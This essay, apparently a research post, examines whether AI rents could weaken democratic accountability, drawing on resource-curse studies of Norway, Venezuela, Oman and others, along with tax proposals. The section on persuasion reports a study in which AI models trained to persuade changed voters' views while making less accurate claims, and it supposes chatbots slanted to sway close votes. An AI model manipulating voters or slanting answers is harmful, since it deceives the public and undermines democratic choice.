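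Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the end of China's zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years, until protests spread across the country in November 2022. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, but it was also under economic strain and needed people to work. The dilemma restrains a ruler only if angering half a million innocent people would do the ruler serious harm. A state that needed nobody's labour and had police who never refused orders could make that mistake and stay in power.

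### Competition between states

Even a government that wants to obey its voters may feel unable to. Duvenaud worries less about any particular party than about the pressure on whichever party wins. Even if every candidate promised to protect people from automation, voters could elect one after another without getting that protection. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect leaders who resist replacing people to lose out to those who do not.

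Drago and Laine support this with *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues argue that states can choose only institutions that let them survive against their rivals. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated early battlefields. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. If AI makes armies of machines stronger than armies of citizens, competition between states could push them back towards rule by a few.

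The strength of this pressure depends on how much generosity costs. Western European countries built large welfare states while facing the Soviet Union, and they did not fall behind. But as Boix notes, public spending on health and education also gave businesses better workers. Payments to people who produce nothing would not have that benefit. Suppose a generous country grows at 8% a year and its rival at 10%. Relative to the generous country's economy, the rival's would grow by about 20% in ten years and 73% in thirty. A country with a large lead could lose ground at that rate for some time, but one fighting for survival could not.

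However, supporting citizens need not slow the country's growth. A government could tax what owners spend and exempt what they reinvest, which would move money from owners' yachts to citizens' rent without reducing investment. Rivals could also agree to limit the race, or allies could share its costs. The argument from competition is therefore strongest against large payouts during a close military race, and much weaker against keeping everyone out of poverty.

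### Persuasion and the appeal of a strong leader

If owners could change voters' minds, they would have less need to ignore them. In the United States, according to Boix, the richest 0.01% of households supplied 10–15% of federal campaign donations until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. AI could make that money more effective, because a campaign could afford to argue individually with millions of voters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people and found that conversations with the models could change political views. Training the models to persuade made them more effective but made their claims less accurate.

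Both sides of a tax referendum could use such models, which would limit the damage if they had similar budgets and equally good AI. The two sides in California's billionaire tax campaign had very different budgets. Companies that run popular chatbots would have a further advantage, because they could slant the answers to everyday questions. Even a small shift in opinion could decide a close vote if all the widely used chatbots were slanted the same way.

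Voters may also give away their own protections, which can be rational, as Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik explain in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013). Courts and legislatures stop a president from getting rich in office, but a president who earns little from the job is cheap for a wealthy elite to bribe. If voters think the elite is buying policy, they may prefer a president with fewer checks, who will take more but cost more to bribe. In 2008, Ecuador's voters approved a constitution that strengthened the presidency, with 64% in favour.

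AI could create these conditions in rich democracies. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Matthew Botvinick (2026), in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, warns that anger at AI could bring to power leaders who would use the technology to dominate everyone. He describes widespread indignation in American debate at a government captured by a few corrupt oligarchs. That September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both spoke on this theme at the same event in Washington. Voters who believe that oligarchs have captured the government have the motive that Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik describe. In the past, a leader who had escaped the courts still needed workers and soldiers, so citizens could sometimes win back what they had given up. If the leader has automated forces, they might not be able to. Making constitutions harder to change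 would help, but it would also protect any limits on taxing wealth that owners had already written into them.

### Acting while citizens still have leverage

Drago and Laine conclude that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". They fear that incentives could turn against citizens while people are still building institutions to protect them. A country might first notice full automation and then complete it within one election cycle, leaving its courts and legislature too slow to check a government that uses AI. Drago and Laine therefore want faster courts and legislatures, but they put more weight on technology that keeps people useful. In the short run, this means tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Later, each person might have an AI agent that knows their judgement and taste and earns them income, which the state would tax. Such agents would preserve some of the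 citizens' leverage only if they worked better with their owners' input than without it, and Drago and Laine admit that people will not stay useful for ever.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argue that governments should legislate before they lose the incentive to look after citizens, and favour a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes, and companies already bill for them. With a 10% tax, a provider would owe ten cents on each dollar it bills. The companies that run the data centres would check the reported usage, and the money would go to the country where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt the tax in groups to resist pressure from the United States and China.

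Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. They limit their case to a period when people earn less from work but still do most of the consuming. Once people had little left to spend, governments would have to tax AI capital instead, but by the paper's reasoning, governments might by then have no incentive to do that. A law meant to last would therefore need to include the capital tax from the start.

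Boix suggests giving everyone some capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots, but only once AI has created a permanently unemployed class. Waiting avoids spending money on a disaster that may never come, but by the time the state decides, citizens may have lost most of their leverage. A law passed in advance can avoid both problems by starting the grants when, for example, labour's share of national income falls below a fixed level.

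Early legislation would make it harder for the people in control to refuse to share, though it would not remove the temptation. In the example, sharing still costs them 25 units after labour's output has fallen to 5, whether or not a law requires it. Without a law, they could keep the money simply by blocking new bills. Once a law was in place and payments had begun, they would have to repeal it openly or defy the courts, and everyone who had come to rely on the money would oppose them.

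## What oil-rich states show about voters and unearned revenue

Governments funded by oil are the closest existing equivalent to governments funded by AI rents, and both sides of the argument cite them. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where minerals worth trillions of dollars lie beneath some of the world's poorest people, while their critics point to Norway. Political scientists have long debated whether resource-rich countries tend to have worse government and poorer citizens than comparable countries, a pattern known as the resource curse. Much of the difference between Congo and Norway seems to depend on whether the country already held free elections when the money arrived.

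### Oil and the survival of autocrats

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than their other characteristics would predict. He found some support for three explanations. Oil lets rulers keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. It also pays for larger security forces. And a country can grow rich on oil without moving people into the skilled jobs that make them harder to rule.

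Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because whatever made Saudi Arabia a monarchy was there before the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight seemed to fit the resource curse, and 19 showed the opposite pattern.

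Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* and reached a different conclusion. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but countries without oil had changed much more. The two groups became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 countries without oil did so more than twice as often as oil states.

Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments took the profits from foreign companies. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western firms kept most of the money from developing countries' oil. A wave of nationalisations then raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one estimate they cite. They lack the data to prove that this caused the curse, but the timing is consistent with it. The average effect is modest, with an extra $2,600 of oil income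 per head lowering a country's democracy score by between one and five points out of 100 over five years, depending on the date they use for the change.

Under the democratic objection, the state would take a large share of AI companies' profits. In autocracies, a similar transfer of oil profits to the state came shortly before the political resource curse appeared, so an autocrat who taxed AI heavily might become harder to remove. Ross (2015) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson agree in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, but they say researchers have reached no consensus on whether a general political curse exists.

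### Countries that were democracies first

Oil seems to harm democracy much less where people already choose their government. In *More oil, less democracy*, Tsui (2011) studied oil discoveries, whose timing and size depend more on geology than on politics. When an autocracy finds 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's endowment, its democracy score is about 15 percentage points below trend three decades later. The estimate nearly doubles when Tsui accounts for oil quality and extraction costs. In democracies, discoveries had essentially no effect.

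Tsui's results were less precise when measured by oil discoveries per person, which suggests that politicians may care more about the total value of the oil than about each citizen's share. This is a concern for large countries, where total AI rents could be enormous.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 developing countries with a weighted mix of countries that had no comparable oil discoveries but had previously followed a similar path. For India, the mix was mostly Japan and Costa Rica. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison mix. Cameroon, for example, scored −4 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, while its mix scored 6.

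India and Colombia were the only two countries with strong democracies beforehand, and neither changed significantly. Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that democracies can avoid the curse, but two countries are a small sample. Resource income was also only about 2% of GDP in India and 7% in Colombia in the years before the event that the study examines, so both governments still needed their taxpayers.

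Venezuela shows what can happen when a state depends more on oil. It became a democracy in 1958 and remained one while much of Latin America fell to military coups. Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, later spent booming oil revenue on popular social programmes while weakening the courts and other checks on his power. In 2009, voters approved abolishing presidential term limits. Poor Venezuelans received a share of the oil money for some years, but they gradually lost the ability to remove the government that distributed it. This fits Ross's view, as described by Masi and Ricciuti, that oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions but can undermine accountability in democracies that are poorer or have weaker institutions.

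Guyana, a newer test, began pumping oil in December 2019. In October 2024, less than a year before an election, its government promised every adult citizen a cash grant worth about $480. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way resource-curse theory predicts. The grant is what we would expect if the democratic objection is right, but Guyana has not had oil long enough to show whether its elections will stay fair.

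### Who owns the source of the money

Oil may have helped Venezuela's democracy at first. *Crude Democracy*, a 2008 book by the political scientist Thad Dunning, argues that resource wealth can support democracy as well as autocracy. A state with oil money can give voters schools and hospitals without taking much from landowners and manufacturers, who then have less reason to back a coup. In Dunning's account, this helped keep Venezuela stable until oil revenue fell in the 1980s and the conflict over redistribution returned.

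Dunning's argument works less well if the wealthy own the source of the rents. Suppose voters want services that cost 25 units. A state with 20 units of oil revenue has to raise only 5 from its elite. If AI companies own the 20 units, the state has to take all 25 from private owners, and elections threaten them as much as they would, on Dunning's argument, in a country without oil. Landlords and manufacturers might still welcome a tax that fell mainly on AI companies, so the wealthy might not unite against it.

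In Bolivia, gas revenue became a cause of conflict between the elite and the elected government instead of helping to avoid it. In 2006, President Evo Morales raised the state's share of revenue from the largest gas fields to 82%. Business and political leaders in the eastern lowlands, where the gas is, campaigned for regional autonomy and a larger share of the money. The dispute turned deadly in 2008, but Bolivia's democracy survived and the state kept the revenue.

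### Norway

Norway is the best evidence that voters can share a windfall and keep control of their government. It found its first large oil field in 1969, more than half a century after all its adult citizens gained the vote. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who advised the country's finance ministry, as saying that Norway also already had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts, and news media that scrutinised the government. Holden doubts that countries at a different stage of development could easily copy its success.

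Companies in Norway pay 78% tax on oil and gas profits, compared with 22% on other profits, and the state also owns large stakes in the fields. It saves the proceeds, about 30% of its revenue, in a fund that invests abroad. In April 2025 the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Over time, governments aim to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which they put at 3% a year. That comes to $51 billion a year, or about $9,000 per person, which the state spends mostly on public services. The limit is a guideline that parliament could drop at any time, but governments have broadly kept to it.

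Norway's 78% rate is far above the 45% that the median voter chose in the earlier model's main example. Norway can charge this much because companies can deduct their investments and cannot move the oil fields. But many rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland after Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022. Land and power stations used for AI are hard to move, like oil fields, while software and company shares can move almost as easily as rich people can.

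Commenters on the online forum LessWrong debated how much Norway's example proves under the post *sense making about extreme power concentration*. One shared Drago and Laine's pessimism and expected that nobody with the power to provide a universal basic income would want to. Another replied that people have less to gain from a coup when there is enough to make everyone fairly rich. This commenter expected that if natural resources grew to 95% of Norway's GDP, the country would remain a democracy and its poorest tenth would live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country today.

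A third participant thought Congo and Nigeria were more typical than Norway. Norway's defender replied that neither was a rich democracy when the money came, and that among countries that were, the record was "100% (1/1)". They acknowledged that this was a single case and that Norway's oil income was far below 95% of GDP.

Norway's success is weak evidence because it is only one case. If every possible survival rate for rich democracies with windfalls is treated as equally likely at the start, one success still leaves a one-in-three chance that the next case fails. Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia also remained democracies through resource booms, and counting them would lower that chance to one in seven, but resources were a smaller part of their economies than of Norway's. In all five countries most working-age adults kept their jobs, so none of these cases shows what happens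 when citizens lose the leverage that work gives them.

### Voters and money they did not pay in

National cases leave open whether voters watch unearned revenue as closely as their own taxes, but studies of local government can test this more directly. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues compared Brazilian towns just above and just below the population thresholds at which federal transfers increase. These towns are much like each other except for the extra money. They found that larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor, yet also helped sitting mayors win re-election.

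Their explanation is that voters see the services they receive more clearly than the total budget. Suppose a mayor has 100 units, spends 80 on services and steals 20. If the budget rises to 150, the mayor can spend 110 and steal 40. Voters notice the better services and reward the mayor, even though the theft has doubled. The money in Brazil came from the federal government rather than oil, but AI rents could create the same problem. Citizens with a growing UBI might be content with a government that kept much more for itself and its friends.

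*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Luis Martínez, 2023) compares two sources of revenue within Colombian towns. Property tax revenue rose when officials updated land valuations, and oil royalties changed with the world price. Colombia's national democracy survived oil, as Masi and Ricciuti found, but an extra peso of royalties still improved local public services less than an extra peso of property tax.

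Experiments suggest that indifferent voters may not be the main reason. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), the political scientist Laura Paler ran an awareness campaign with nearly 1,900 people in an Indonesian district that relied on outside revenue. Participants encouraged to think about paying taxes monitored the budget more and were readier to act against the district's leaders than those who heard about windfalls. But the windfall group also became more critical when they learned how the government was misusing the money. In *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (2021), De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues ran six experiments in Ghana and Uganda and found little difference in how people held leaders to account for taxes, aid and oil.

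Participants in these experiments were told where the money came from, whereas the Brazilian and Colombian voters had to find out for themselves. Taxpayers know they have paid something, but citizens receive no bill when a government collects royalties or AI profits. A government would solve part of this problem by publishing what it receives from each AI company and having independent auditors trace the money. It could also pay AI revenue to citizens and then tax some of it back, so people would see what public services cost them.

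Alaska has tried the first half of that idea. Its oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, under a formula set by state law. In 2016, after low oil prices caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut because the legislature has to approve the spending each year. Since then, politicians have usually paid less than the formula requires, although it remains law. The fund's capital has fared better because the state constitution protects it. Politicians could likewise underpay citizens' promised share of AI rents without repealing the law that promises it, unless that law also secures the payments.

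### Autocrats who share

People without a meaningful vote sometimes receive a large share of oil money too. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned just over $8,000 per head a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

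Oman had a head start because it began exporting oil in the 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' fear of being overthrown explains much of the remaining difference. Oman's rulers faced a Marxist rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win people over. In a worldwide comparison, Eibl and Hertog found that threats to overthrow the central government led to better welfare in oil-rich states but not in oil-poor ones. Saudi Arabia's king similarly promised about $130 billion in benefits and other spending in 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world. Automated repression could remove this motive for spending on citizens.

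Some writing on AI overlooks oil states that share their revenue with citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman both provide citizens with free schooling and healthcare, and Saudi Arabia is a high-income country. Irwin and colleagues wrongly group the two with Venezuela as oil states where most citizens "live in abject poverty". Extreme poverty did become widespread in Venezuela, but only after its oil industry and the rest of its economy collapsed.

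The Gulf also complicates the idea that people get a share because the state needs their labour. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but have little claim on the oil money. Citizens receive far more, although the economy depends on them much less. Sharing costs less when there are so few citizens, and rulers still want their loyalty. Even so, these states show that people can live comfortably for decades without doing most of their country's work, though these citizens have almost no power to change the government.

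### How AI differs from oil

Autocrats with AI rents might be more secure than autocrats with oil. An oil state needs some workers and soldiers. It also depends on foreign customers, who can impose sanctions or find other suppliers, and its income falls when prices drop or production declines. *Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments*, a paper published by the Center for Global Development, describes one likely result. Competition could also reduce AI companies' profits, but the income might then go to the owners of chips, energy and land.

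AI rents could also be much larger than most oil rents. Natural resources provided less than 7% of GDP on average across the countries in Masi and Ricciuti's data. Wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so replacing most workers could create rents as large as very few oil states have had. The finding that oil does little harm to democracies comes mostly from countries with windfalls far smaller than that.

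However, the leading AI companies are mostly American, and the United States was a rich democracy with a varied economy long before AI. Oil has done the most political damage in countries that lacked these advantages, such as Equatorial Guinea, while American voters start from a position much more like Norway's.

The main difference from Norway is who would pay. When Norway introduced its special oil tax in 1975, many of the companies it taxed were foreign, including the American firm that found the first large field. They could lobby and threaten to leave, but they had no votes in Norway and little influence over its parties or newspapers. The American government would be taxing some of its own richest citizens, who already fund election campaigns and own some of the platforms where voters get their news.
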